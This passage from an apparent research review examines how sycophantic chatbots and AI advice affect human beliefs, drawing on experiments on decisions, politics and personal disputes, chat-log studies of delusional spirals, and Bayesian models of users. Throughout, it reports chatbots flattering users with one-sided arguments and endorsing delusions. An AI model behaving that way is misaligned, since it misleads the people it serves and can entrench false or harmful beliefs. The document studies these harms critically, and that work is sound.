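When people took the network's place in the chain, the bias did not grow. Part of the difference was in how participants saw their partner. They switched to a disagreeing AI's answer 33% of the time, but to a disagreeing person's only 11% of the time. When they believed the AI was a person, they switched 17% of the time. Glickman and Sharot point out that it can be rational to learn from a source you believe is better than you. It also helps when the source really is better. In a separate task, where people estimated what share of moving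 dots was heading to the right, an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points.

This experiment ran the loop only once and didn't train another network on the third group's answers, so it can't show whether the bias would have kept growing, as in lock-in, or levelled off. People also had some ability to correct themselves. Each group started with a slight bias towards sad, which shrank with practice until the AI brought it back.

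The later paper *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* found that GPT-4o and other language models showed a larger bias than humans when judging people's competence from their faces, so amplification isn't limited to small networks trained on one task. Glickman and Sharot had left open whether a learned bias lasts. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) describes an earlier study by Vicente and Matute, in which people kept making a biased AI's mistakes on a simulated diagnosis task after it had stopped helping them. In Vicente and Matute's new experiments, telling people the AI was wrong 20% of the time reduced this more than telling them it was right 80% of the time. A general warning also helped, but people who had both the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone.

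Mixing people and AIs may also slow the loss of diversity. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which networks of AIs that revised each other's stories became less diverse, while mixed networks of people and AIs balanced creativity and diversity better. It also cites preliminary evidence that opinions end up less polarised in mixed networks. The lock-in model has no mechanism for this difference, because people and AIs in it reason the same way and differ only in whom they listen to.

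## What experiments and chat logs show about flattering chatbots

The models of a single conversation predict that someone who talks with a flattering chatbot will move further in the direction she was already leaning. Batista and Griffiths's rule-discovery experiment fits this prediction, since most people who used the default chatbot failed to find the rule but still grew more confident. Experiments on decisions, politics and quarrels had more mixed results, partly because each compared flattery with something different.

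### Thirty decisions

The broadest test is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 US adults, each of whom made ten decisions from a set of thirty. Some had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill, and others depended on the participant's preferences, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Conlon and Schwardmann took the tasks from earlier work by other economists, so they couldn't pick ones that suited a hypothesis.

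Participants read about a decision and said which way they were leaning. A third of the time, they then chose without help. Otherwise, they first talked for about three minutes with a chatbot that ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. The opening message included their leaning. In half of these conversations, the chatbot had a baseline prompt that imitated consumer products like ChatGPT. In the other half, the chatbot was also instructed to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

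Even the baseline chatbot was sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann listed the considerations on each side of every decision and had another language model check which ones the chatbot raised. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, and it agreed with participants more than it disagreed in all thirty tasks.

To measure polarisation, they compared the average final choice of people who had leaned one way with that of people who had leaned the other. The table gives this gap, measured in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chatbot.

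| What participants did before choosing | Arguments that supported their leaning | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | – | 1.03 |
| Talked with the baseline chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| Talked with the more sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The baseline chatbot brought the groups closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, with both groups moving about equally far. The estimated effect was convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only one task, in which people said what they would pay for two bags of coffee, showed even a marginally significant move apart. Results were similar for moral and non-moral decisions, and for simple and complex ones. The more sycophantic chatbot removed about 85% of the convergence, so flattery did push people towards their initial leaning, but it left the groups no further apart than if they had talked to nobody.

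Few researchers expected this result. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science. Of these, 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, and 82% predicted that it would drive choices apart. Only six expected the baseline chatbot to bring choices together and sycophancy to work against that effect.

The experts were predicting the effect on a slightly different measure, where it was smaller, at 0.13 standard deviations. Three of the tasks offered only two options. Someone who already favours one of them can only switch to the other, so random changes of mind look like moderation. For those tasks the experts' measure used people's certainty instead of their choices, so the smaller figure is probably safer to quote.

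### Why an agreeable adviser can pull people back

These results seem hard to reconcile with the naive user in the earlier models. If she treated every argument as equally strong, and 62% of them supported her view, she would have moved further toward it. If she had leaned the other way, the share of arguments for a given option would have changed by about 24 percentage points. In Chandra and colleagues' model, that would correspond to a sycophancy rate of about 0.24, which is above the level at which false certainty can sustain itself.

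A Bayesian can still move the other way if the arguments against her leaning tell her more. The following calculation uses the published shares of arguments but is not from the paper. Suppose each supporting argument adds *s* to her log-odds that her leaning is right, and each opposing argument subtracts *r* times as much. An average argument from the baseline chatbot then changes her log-odds by

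(0.62 − 0.38*r*) × *s*

This is negative when *r* is above 1.6, so she then moves away from her leaning. For the more sycophantic chatbot the expression is 0.77 − 0.23*r*, which is zero when *r* is about 3.4. So if opposing arguments are worth a little over three times as much as supporting ones, the baseline chatbot moves her away from her leaning and the more sycophantic one doesn't change her view, which is roughly what happened.

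Opposing arguments could be worth this much because they are more often new. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who lean towards an option are more likely to have neglected the reasons against it. An argument that someone has already taken into account has a likelihood ratio of 1. If she has already thought of four-fifths of the arguments on her own side but only a third of those on the other, an opposing argument is 3.3 times as likely to be new to her.

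She might also allow for the flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann compare this to an employer who discounts a perfect transcript because everybody gets A's. In the Chandra model, if a user knows that her chatbot always picks the more pleasing of two true facts, a fact against her opinion should move her log-odds three times as far as a fact in favour. This matches the ratio above, probably by coincidence, but it shows that the required asymmetry isn't extreme. A third suggestion, which has less to do with Bayes' rule, is that a little validation may make people more willing to listen to the rest of what the chatbot says.

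Several other findings suggest that people were learning something. On tasks with a correct answer, the baseline chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version pushed choices further apart, whereas it should have brought them closer together if people had simply recoiled from the flattery. The effect was no larger on tasks where people deliberated for longer, so extra thinking time doesn't explain it. The share of supporting arguments best predicted how far choices moved, followed by the chatbot's agreement and then its flattering tone.

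Talking with the baseline chatbot made people 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations more certain that they had made the best choice. That could be justified, because better-informed people should be more certain. But the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more and reduced errors less, although the difference in errors wasn't always significant. A naive user who heard more one-sided arguments would change in the same way.

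The experiment is a poor guide to conversations that last for weeks. Participants talked for a few minutes about problems that were new to them, and few probably cared deeply about their initial leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann say that flattery may have a larger effect on subjects tied to people's identity or self-esteem.

### Political attitudes

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied political views in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group's chatbot had instructions to validate their view, and another's to question it. A third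 group used GPT-4o without special instructions, and a control group chatted with it about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and extended the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

The validating chatbot made attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised certainty by 4.04 points, according to Iyer (2025), *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. The questioning chatbot made attitudes less extreme by 2.28 points. Rathje and colleagues had expected the uninstructed chatbot to make attitudes more extreme too, but they found no significant effect on extremity.

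In both experiments, more flattery pushed people towards their existing view, but an ordinary chatbot did not make the average person more extreme. The heavily flattering chatbot polarised political attitudes but not economic choices. A likely reason is that participants had heard the arguments about gun control many times, so a chatbot had less new information to offer them than it did on an unfamiliar question, such as how much to save for a simulated drought.

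In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the effect of validation from the effect of facts. Validating chatbots either gave facts supporting the participant's view or only affirmed it, while disagreeing chatbots either gave facts against the view or only disagreed. Participants' attitudes were more extreme after talking with a validating chatbot than with a disagreeing one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

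A Bayesian model can explain this well. Facts give people evidence about gun control, which praise hardly does, but even true facts will mislead people who don't allow for how the chatbot chose them. Participants apparently didn't allow for this, because they saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. Someone who is already confident has some reason to distrust a source that contradicts her, but she will then miss the bias in sources that agree with her, which affects her most.

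*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) also found that content mattered more than tone, in a preregistered experiment on ranked-choice voting, a policy that many people know little about. Participants received search results that favoured or opposed the policy, in a neutral or highly sycophantic style. The slant of the results strongly affected their attitudes, and the sycophancy had a smaller effect.

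### Who was right in a quarrel

The largest effects come from conversations about personal conflicts. Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues published the full version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* in Science in March 2026, with three preregistered experiments and 2,405 participants. In the first two, people imagined being someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with an approving or a disapproving chatbot over eight turns.

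| Experiment | How far "in the right" people felt (seven-point scale) | Willingness to make amends (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply from an AI | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as from an AI or a person | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Each number is the average for approving replies minus the average for disapproving ones. In an exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving replies. The effect was about the same whether the reply was warm or machine-like.

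However, every participant in these experiments received either approval or disapproval, so the differences don't show how much approval alone changed people's minds. Part of each difference comes from disapproval making people less sure of themselves. Cheng, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as mild approval. In the political experiments, which had a control group, validation produced about 54% of the gap in extremity between users of the validating and questioning chatbots. If the same share applied to the live conversations, approval would account for a little over half a point of the difference.

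For an ideal user, approval should account for less than that. The chatbot has heard only her side of the quarrel, as she chose to tell it, so its approval adds little to what she already believed. Disapproval would be more surprising, and therefore more informative.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of approval, because it compares a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In a preregistered study of 1,099 people, reported in a footnote, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more, or make them worse at taking that person's perspective, than a conversation with the neutral one did. Blame isn't the same as feeling in the right, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that disapproval caused much of that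 effect.

Participants in Cheng and Lee's study trusted a reply less and rated it lower when told it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced their judgement of the dispute about as much. This is hard to reconcile with any Bayesian model of the listener, because someone who thinks a source is less reliable should give its verdict a likelihood ratio closer to 1 and change their judgement less.

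### Three weeks of flattery

A spiral requires effects to build up, and a single conversation provides little evidence of whether they do, so Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Participants in three groups each had twelve conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, with a version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, depending on the group. A fourth group had no conversations. The researchers added a second step to the neutral version to remove any validation left in its replies.

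People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better understood by it, and this feeling grew over the three weeks. Their certainty after each conversation stayed flat or declined slightly, and didn't differ significantly from that of people who used the neutral chatbot. They also didn't rate themselves significantly higher against the average person, although Rathje and colleagues had found that sycophantic chatbots inflate people's opinion of themselves.

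Ordinary users showed no sign of growing steadily more certain of their beliefs over three weeks of regular flattery. But the design made such escalation unlikely, because each conversation started with no history and participants could change topics each time. In the models, confidence builds up because successive replies bear on the same claim.

Ibrahim and colleagues did find a different harm. People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, and they became nearly as willing to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family. This matters indirectly for the accuracy of their beliefs, because friends and family are the people most likely to give them an independent opinion.

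Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people want more flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to. But participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the baseline. Ordinary chatbots may already give people as much validation as they like, and people may want more of it when discussing their own lives than when choosing an investment.

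### Conversations that ended in delusion

It would be unethical to induce a delusion to study it, so the evidence about severe cases comes from records. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had developed delusions while using chatbots. Many believed that the chatbot was sentient or that they had made it so, and many held pseudoscientific theories mixed with mysticism. A language model labelled 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

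The researchers wanted to know whether the chatbots had influenced the users, or had only echoed beliefs that would have developed anyway. Their model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion from the delusional messages before it. For a user's message,

log-odds = user's baseline + influence of the chatbot's messages + influence of her own earlier messages

A matching equation describes the chatbot's messages, making four paths of influence in all. Each delusional message acts along two of them, influencing both the other party and its sender. This influence fades by a constant proportion each time the party it affects takes a turn. If new influence arrives faster than the old fades, it accumulates.

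The table shows the estimates in natural log-odds. The column for three turns follows from the paper's estimates of strength and decay but does not appear in the paper.

| Path | Initial strength of one message | Half-life in turns | Strength after three turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
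| User on herself | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.55 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user started out much weaker but lasted longer, and by the third turn it was the larger of the two. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest overall, because it faded most slowly and chatbots produced delusional messages more often than users did. For about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, this influence alone multiplied the odds of endorsing a delusion by more than seven.

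Mehta and colleagues then removed the path from chatbot to user and fitted the model again. The two-way version fitted significantly better (p < 0.001), but with nearly 400,000 messages, even a slight influence would be statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published fit suggests that adding the path made each user message only about 0.8% more probable on average, so the chatbot's recent messages help only slightly in predicting what a user writes next.

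### Order in time is not proof of cause

The test uses Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger. If adding the chatbot's past messages predicts the user's next message better than her own past messages do alone, the chatbot's messages may be influencing her. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. For example, a user might become excited about an idea over an evening. The chatbot matches her tone and states the belief outright, and she states it in her next message. The chatbot's earlier message helps to predict hers, but her excitement could have caused both.

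The same problem may affect the estimate of the chatbot's influence on itself even more. If a conversation stays on a delusional theme for an hour, many of the chatbot's messages will endorse the delusion. The model will tend to count this as each message influencing the next, even if the shared theme makes them alike.

The labels add some uncertainty. When the language model labelled a user's message as delusional, the majority of three human raters agreed only 67% of the time. The model also read the three preceding messages for context, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made it more likely to mislabel the user's next message as delusional. The chatbot would then appear to have influenced the user even if it had not.

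The chat logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* came from participants recruited through media contacts or a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. The study left out logs that showed no evidence of delusion. Such a sample can show what delusional spirals look like, but not how common they are or how they differ from harmless conversations. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages had some marker of sycophancy, but without similar logs from people who held odd ideas and came to no harm, it is impossible to tell how much sycophancy contributed to the outcome.

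In principle, the findings from the logs and the experiments can both be correct. An average person with a practical question usually gets enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. Someone who asks a chatbot whether it has become conscious gets hardly any independent information, because the chatbot is both the subject and the source. The Bayesian models would predict more drift in the second case even if the sycophancy rate were the same in both.

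### A chatbot that follows its own earlier answers

If the chatbot's influence on itself is real, the simple Bayesian models leave out the strongest influence in the chat logs, because neither the chatbot in the Chandra model nor the AI in Batista and Griffiths's model has any memory. If a user voices a doubt, Chandra's chatbot may affirm that doubt too, which can help her abandon a false belief.

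A chatbot that sticks to what it has said would close off that route. In the extreme case, the chatbot flatters the user's first opinion and then repeats itself regardless of what she says, and every naive user who begins with the falsehood will become certain of it. Consistency could also protect the user, since a chatbot that began with the right answer would keep to it while she wavered. Either way, the first few messages matter much more when the chatbot is consistent.

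A user who knew about this habit could correct for it by counting all the messages that follow from one earlier answer as a single judgement. Starting a new chat should also help, if the chatbot doesn't carry memories over from the old one.

Reducing flattery may therefore not be enough to end a spiral that has already begun. Developers usually test how a chatbot responds to a simulated user with a delusional belief. Mehta and colleagues recommend also testing whether the chatbot can recover after endorsing the delusion.

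### Talking people out of a belief

Dialogue with an AI can also weaken false beliefs that people already hold firmly. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Science, 2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they thought supported it. GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reduce the belief, then replied to that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction persisted two months later.

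The AI in that experiment did almost the opposite of what a sycophant does. Each participant had already stated her own evidence, so the AI could use its replies to present facts she hadn't considered, and there was no reason for it to favor the ones she would like. Rathje and colleagues' questioning chatbots moved people in the same direction, though by only a couple of points, on questions where opinions depend on values as well as facts.

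These results show that people can change their minds when an AI contradicts them, but an AI with the opposite instructions could use the same method to promote a falsehood. The results also may not apply to people already in a spiral. Mehta and colleagues point out that contradicting a clinical delusion is often ineffective, and their model measured only the effect of chatbots endorsing delusions, not of chatbots refusing to endorse them or correcting them.

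## How people update on AI advice, and what ideal-user models say about them

Experiments with chatbots can show how far people's opinions moved, but seldom how far they should have moved, because nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a chatbot's argument. When an AI instead gives a probability or a one-line verdict on many cases with known answers, researchers can calculate how far its advice should have moved people and compare that with how far it did. The results are relevant to Chandra and colleagues' claim, made about their simulations, that real people can resist a flattering chatbot at most as well as an ideal Bayesian can.

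### Radiologists and an AI that reads the same X-ray

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. In some cases the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, or both. The AI used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each condition. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

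The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%. This did not make them more accurate on average, even though a statistical combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own would have outperformed 86% of them. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy.

The average stayed flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped when they gave a condition a very low probability and did harm when the probability was intermediate. They helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed the performance of those who had been confident that the patient was healthy. A Bayesian who understood the AI would never do worse on average with its predictions than without them, because she would ignore any uninformative ones. So the radiologists either departed from Bayes'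 rule or misunderstood the AI, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open which.

To find the source of the errors, they fitted a formula that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980:

new log-odds = *b* × log of the AI's likelihood ratio + *d* × own log-odds

For a Bayesian, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the likelihood ratio accounts for what she has already seen in the X-ray. The best-fitting version had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. In this version, they also used a likelihood ratio that would be right only if the AI's prediction were independent of their own reading. This second error is a more general form of the correlation neglect that Enke and Zimmermann found.

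### Why underweighting is harmless and ignoring overlap isn't

Suppose a radiologist orders a follow-up when she thinks a condition is at least one-third likely (odds of 1:2). Her own reading gives odds of 1:4. The AI's prediction, allowing for what she has already seen, has a likelihood ratio of 9, so the correct odds are 9:4. If she gives the prediction half its proper weight in log-odds, she multiplies her odds by 3 and reaches 3:4. This is too low, but still enough for her to order a follow-up she would have missed without the AI. If the likelihood ratio had been 3, half weight would have taken her only to about 1.7:4, and she would have missed the follow-up, as she would have without the AI.

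Her updated odds always fall between her own odds and the correct ones, so whenever the AI changes her decision, it changes it to the one a Bayesian would make. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this holds for anyone who underweights the AI but gives their own evidence full weight and uses the correct likelihood ratio. Someone who overweights the AI may switch to a decision a Bayesian would not make. For example, if the AI's likelihood ratio is 1.5, the correct odds are 1.5:4 and no follow-up is needed, but someone who gives the AI double weight reaches 2.25:4 and orders one.

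Ignoring overlap is worse, because it can move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have the condition, the radiologist puts this patient's chance at 50% from the X-ray, and the AI's prediction is 30%. Taken alone, that prediction is evidence for the condition, because it is twice the base rate, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. A radiologist who treats it as an independent opinion will raise her estimate, to 56% if she gives it a weight of 0.26. But the AI based its prediction on the same X-ray. Given how worrying the image looks to her, 30% is probably lower than she should have expected from the AI, and so a reason to lower her estimate. Consistent with this account, the radiologists' probabilities rose on average when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, while a Bayesian's would have fallen.

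Agarwal and colleagues sorted the cases by how ignoring the overlap would change a radiologist's belief. The average error, meaning the gap between a radiologist's reported probability and the specialists' verdict, was 0.22.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of cases | Change in error when the AI was shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, too far | 52% | +0.032 |
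| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, these effects average almost exactly zero, which could explain how a good AI left average accuracy unchanged. This explanation is tentative because the researchers had not preregistered the analysis, and it assumes that a radiologist's reported probabilities capture everything that she and the AI both saw. It also applies to the group average, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI.

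The naive user in Chandra and colleagues' model also ignores a dependence. She takes every reply as impartial, although the reply depends on the opinion she has just stated. If a chatbot always agrees, its agreement deserves no weight, so giving it less weight reduces the damage but doesn't remove it.

### One-line verdicts on photographs

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied vaguer advice. (DGP stands for data-generating process, meaning how a message is produced.) They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs each and asked how likely it was that the person pictured was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's advice, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. Accurate probabilities raised their chance of a bonus. The study collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the advice. The AI was right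 76% of the time, while participants' estimates were on the correct side of 50% only 62% of the time before the advice and 66% after it.

Participants did not change their answer in 79% of cases. On average, the advice "Over 21" had no detectable effect on people who already put the chance of "Over 21" above 62%, and the advice "Under 21" had no detectable effect on people who put that chance below 31%. People shifted their answers the most when the AI contradicted something they were nearly sure of.

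The table compares these movements with Bayes' rule, assuming the AI's verdict was independent of the participant's own impression of the photograph. The Bayesian figures combine a typical starting belief for each group with the AI's published hit rates, which give "Over 21" a likelihood ratio of 2.75 and "Under 21" a ratio of 4 in the other direction.

| Belief that the person is over 21 | AI's verdict | Change under Bayes' rule | Average actual change |
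|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | +4 points | +29 points |
| 45% | Over 21 | +24 points | +8 points |
| 70% | Over 21 | +17 points | about 0 |
| 55% | Under 21 | −32 points | −8 points |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | −7 points | −20 points |

People reacted too little in the middle of the scale and too much at the extremes. Some of the overreaction may come from the slider, since a person who sets it to 2% may be only fairly sure. Participants were also wrong often enough that backing down may have been wise.

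Two rules that don't use likelihood ratios describe this behaviour well. Under the contraction rule, a person moves a fixed share of the way towards the belief she thinks the advice represents. In the fitted version, "Over 21" moves her 30% of the way to 85%. Under inertial updating, she keeps her belief if it already agrees with the advice, and otherwise moves part of the way to 50%, the nearest belief that doesn't contradict it. With the fitted share of 56%, someone at 2.5% moves to 29%, close to the 32% that Kovach and colleagues observed. Each rule captured about 91% of the predictable variation in the pooled data. A Bayesian formula like the one for the radiologists captured 42%, even though it had three adjustable numbers and inertial updating had one.

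But the Bayesian formula described about a third of participants better than a more flexible version of inertial updating did.

The formula's poor fit also doesn't prove that the others were unreasonable. If the AI responds only to features of a face that the participant has already considered, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and she is right to ignore it. As Kovach and colleagues point out, a suitable assumption about this overlap could justify almost any change of belief, except a change from complete certainty. But the participants' first judgements correlated only weakly with the AI's verdicts (0.23), so its agreement was evidence, and most of them didn't use it. Telling half of them how often the AI was right hardly changed how they updated.

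This caution may not be specific to AI advice. Kovach and colleagues re-examined data from an earlier experiment in which the same advice was labeled as coming from either a human or an AI, and people updated in much the same way under both labels.

### Learning how far to trust an AI

Chandra and colleagues' informed user knows that the chatbot may be flattering her, but she also has to learn how often it does. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested an easier version of this skill. They had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, for ten rounds each. After every round, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future.

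A Bayesian can treat her initial estimate of an AI's accuracy as if it came from a number of past cases, then add the new ones. If she expects 70% accuracy as firmly as if she had seen ten cases, two failures should lower her estimate to 7/12, or 58%. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as this kind of calculation required. They also carried some of their trust from one task to the next, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. Ten points more trust at the end of one task predicted three to four points more at the start of the next.

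In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) re-examined the data and found that 67% of the reports hadn't moved at all, so "half as far" describes individuals' behavior poorly. The slope relating actual changes to Bayesian ones was 0.49 across all reports and 0.95 among those that moved, with 1 meaning that the changes matched on average. People may therefore have updated rarely, but by about the right amount when they did. However, counting only the reports that moved makes updating look stronger than it was, and people who round their answers or get tired may leave the slider in place even when their beliefs have changed.

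The informed user has a harder task than people who are shown the correct answer every time, because nobody tells her which replies were flattery. If people adjust their trust slowly even with that feedback, they will probably recognise a flatterer more slowly than the informed user does. The carry-over between tasks also makes it risky to judge a chatbot by subjects on which it doesn't flatter.

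### The upper-limit argument

Chandra and colleagues write that their ideal users provide a "theoretical upper bound on the robustness we can expect from humans". If a type of chatbot can mislead even an ideal reasoner, they say, it should be no surprise if it misleads people. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The modelled user reasons ideally.
2. Nobody who reasons less than ideally can be harder to mislead than someone who reasons ideally.
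3. Real people have no protection that the model leaves out.
4. The modelled user sometimes becomes certain of a falsehood because the chatbot flatters her.

If all of these claims are true, real people are at least as vulnerable as the ideal user. The simulations support the claim that the ideal user is vulnerable, at least under the published settings, but the other claims are open to dispute.

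### Whether the modelled user is ideal

The naive user reasons ideally, but from the false assumption that chatbots are impartial. Information is guaranteed not to harm a Bayesian on average only if the Bayesian's assumptions are correct, so a less careful but more suspicious thinker could easily do better than the naive user.

Defenders of the argument can answer the objection by pointing to the informed user, who has a correct model of the chatbot and still spirals somewhat more often than she would with an impartial one. But her risk, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible, is at most about 1%, so the high rates of false certainty in the simulations all come from users with a false model.

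### Errors that protect

With correct assumptions, Bayes' rule makes beliefs as accurate as possible on average, but it doesn't minimise the risk of false certainty. Anyone who lets imperfect evidence take her to 99% confidence will sometimes be wrong. A user who ignores every reply will never spiral into false certainty, but she won't learn anything. A worse reasoner can therefore be harder to mislead, and the experiments suggest that many people are like this.

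The next table shows how the habits found in these experiments would affect a user in Chandra and colleagues' model who starts at 50% and hears only agreement. The figures are calculated from the published estimates and do not appear in any of the papers.

| How she responds to each reply | Where endless agreement takes her |
|---|---|
| Takes it at face value (naive user) | Past 99% after 12 replies |
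| Gives it 26% of its weight | Past 99% after 44 replies |
| Gives it 26% of its weight and shrinks her existing log-odds by 12% | Never past 71% |
| Contraction rule | Never past 86% |
| Inertial updating | Stays at 50% (at most 68% in the flexible version) |

Underweighting the chatbot's replies mainly delays a spiral. The tipping point, below which the user tends to drift towards the falsehood, depends on how often each side gets support, not on how far each reply moves her. If the chatbot flatters her in 80% of its replies, underweighting lowers her chance of eventually becoming certain of the falsehood only from about 44% to 39%, though many of these users would need more than 100 rounds to get there. Habits that keep pulling her back towards the middle, or that make her disregard agreement, rule out false certainty, but they also prevent an honest chatbot from ever making her certain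 of the truth.

### Short verdicts and long conversations

The table isn't a forecast of how people update in conversation, because the AI in these experiments gave its view of each case without having heard the person's opinion, offered no reasons and didn't argue. Nobody has checked whether people apply the same rule repeatedly to one claim.

The answer "Over 21" alone gives little new information to someone who already thinks so. A chatbot that agrees with someone usually adds reasons or examples, and some of these may be new to them. In Batista and Griffiths's rule-discovery experiment, people became more confident when they saw examples that fitted their guesses, so people don't always ignore confirmation when it comes with examples.

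Kovach and colleagues expect that language models could be more persuasive and seem more human than the AI assistant they studied, and that this might change the updating rule itself. Agarwal and colleagues also leave open whether their findings extend to generative AI. Conversation length may also matter, since *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that extended conversations can amplify delusion-related language, most strongly on themes where people interpret what is happening to them, such as threats or their own importance. A person's language can change more than her beliefs do, but this amplification can't begin when she receives only one line of advice.

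### Friends, other sources and the option to stop

The user in the model hears only from the chatbot. Nielsen and Osler (2026) argue in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that, for most people, a chatbot is one voice in a wider network of relationships, and that friends and family push back where the chatbot does not.

Suppose a naive user in the model is already certain of a falsehood, and the chatbot flatters her in half of its replies. Each reply then strengthens her false belief a little on average. A friend who judges the matter independently and is right 80% of the time weakens it by about five times as much with each judgement, so one such judgement for every five replies would be enough to stop her false certainty from sustaining itself. But each judgement would have to be new, because repeating an earlier one adds no evidence, while the model's chatbot brings up new facts in every round.

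This protection is weakest for the people who most need it. Nielsen and Osler expect a chatbot to have far more influence on someone who is isolated or already struggling with her mental health. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues and Eugene Torres's break with his family both suggest that heavy use may also weaken the network. A chatbot can also dismiss the outside evidence itself, and *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines conversations in which chatbots sometimes did so when confronted with it.

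Real users can also leave, whereas the simulated user always talks for 100 rounds. Under the published settings, anyone who starts undecided and leaves within eleven replies can't reach 99% confidence. How much this protects people depends on who leaves. If people tend to stop when a chatbot contradicts them, the long conversations will mostly be ones in which it agrees.

### Wishes and attachment

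Real people also have weaknesses that the ideal user lacks, and these count in favour of Chandra and colleagues' conclusion. For example, the ideal user doesn't care which answer is true, so she isn't prone to wishful thinking. The Bayesian formula that Kovach and colleagues fitted includes a term for a constant pull towards one answer, which could represent wishful thinking. Even a small pull would matter in a long conversation, because an impartial chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model multiplies the odds on the truth by only about 1.08 per reply in a typical run. If a user's wishes multiplied her odds on a pleasant falsehood by 1.09 per reply, she would drift towards it even if the chatbot never flattered her.

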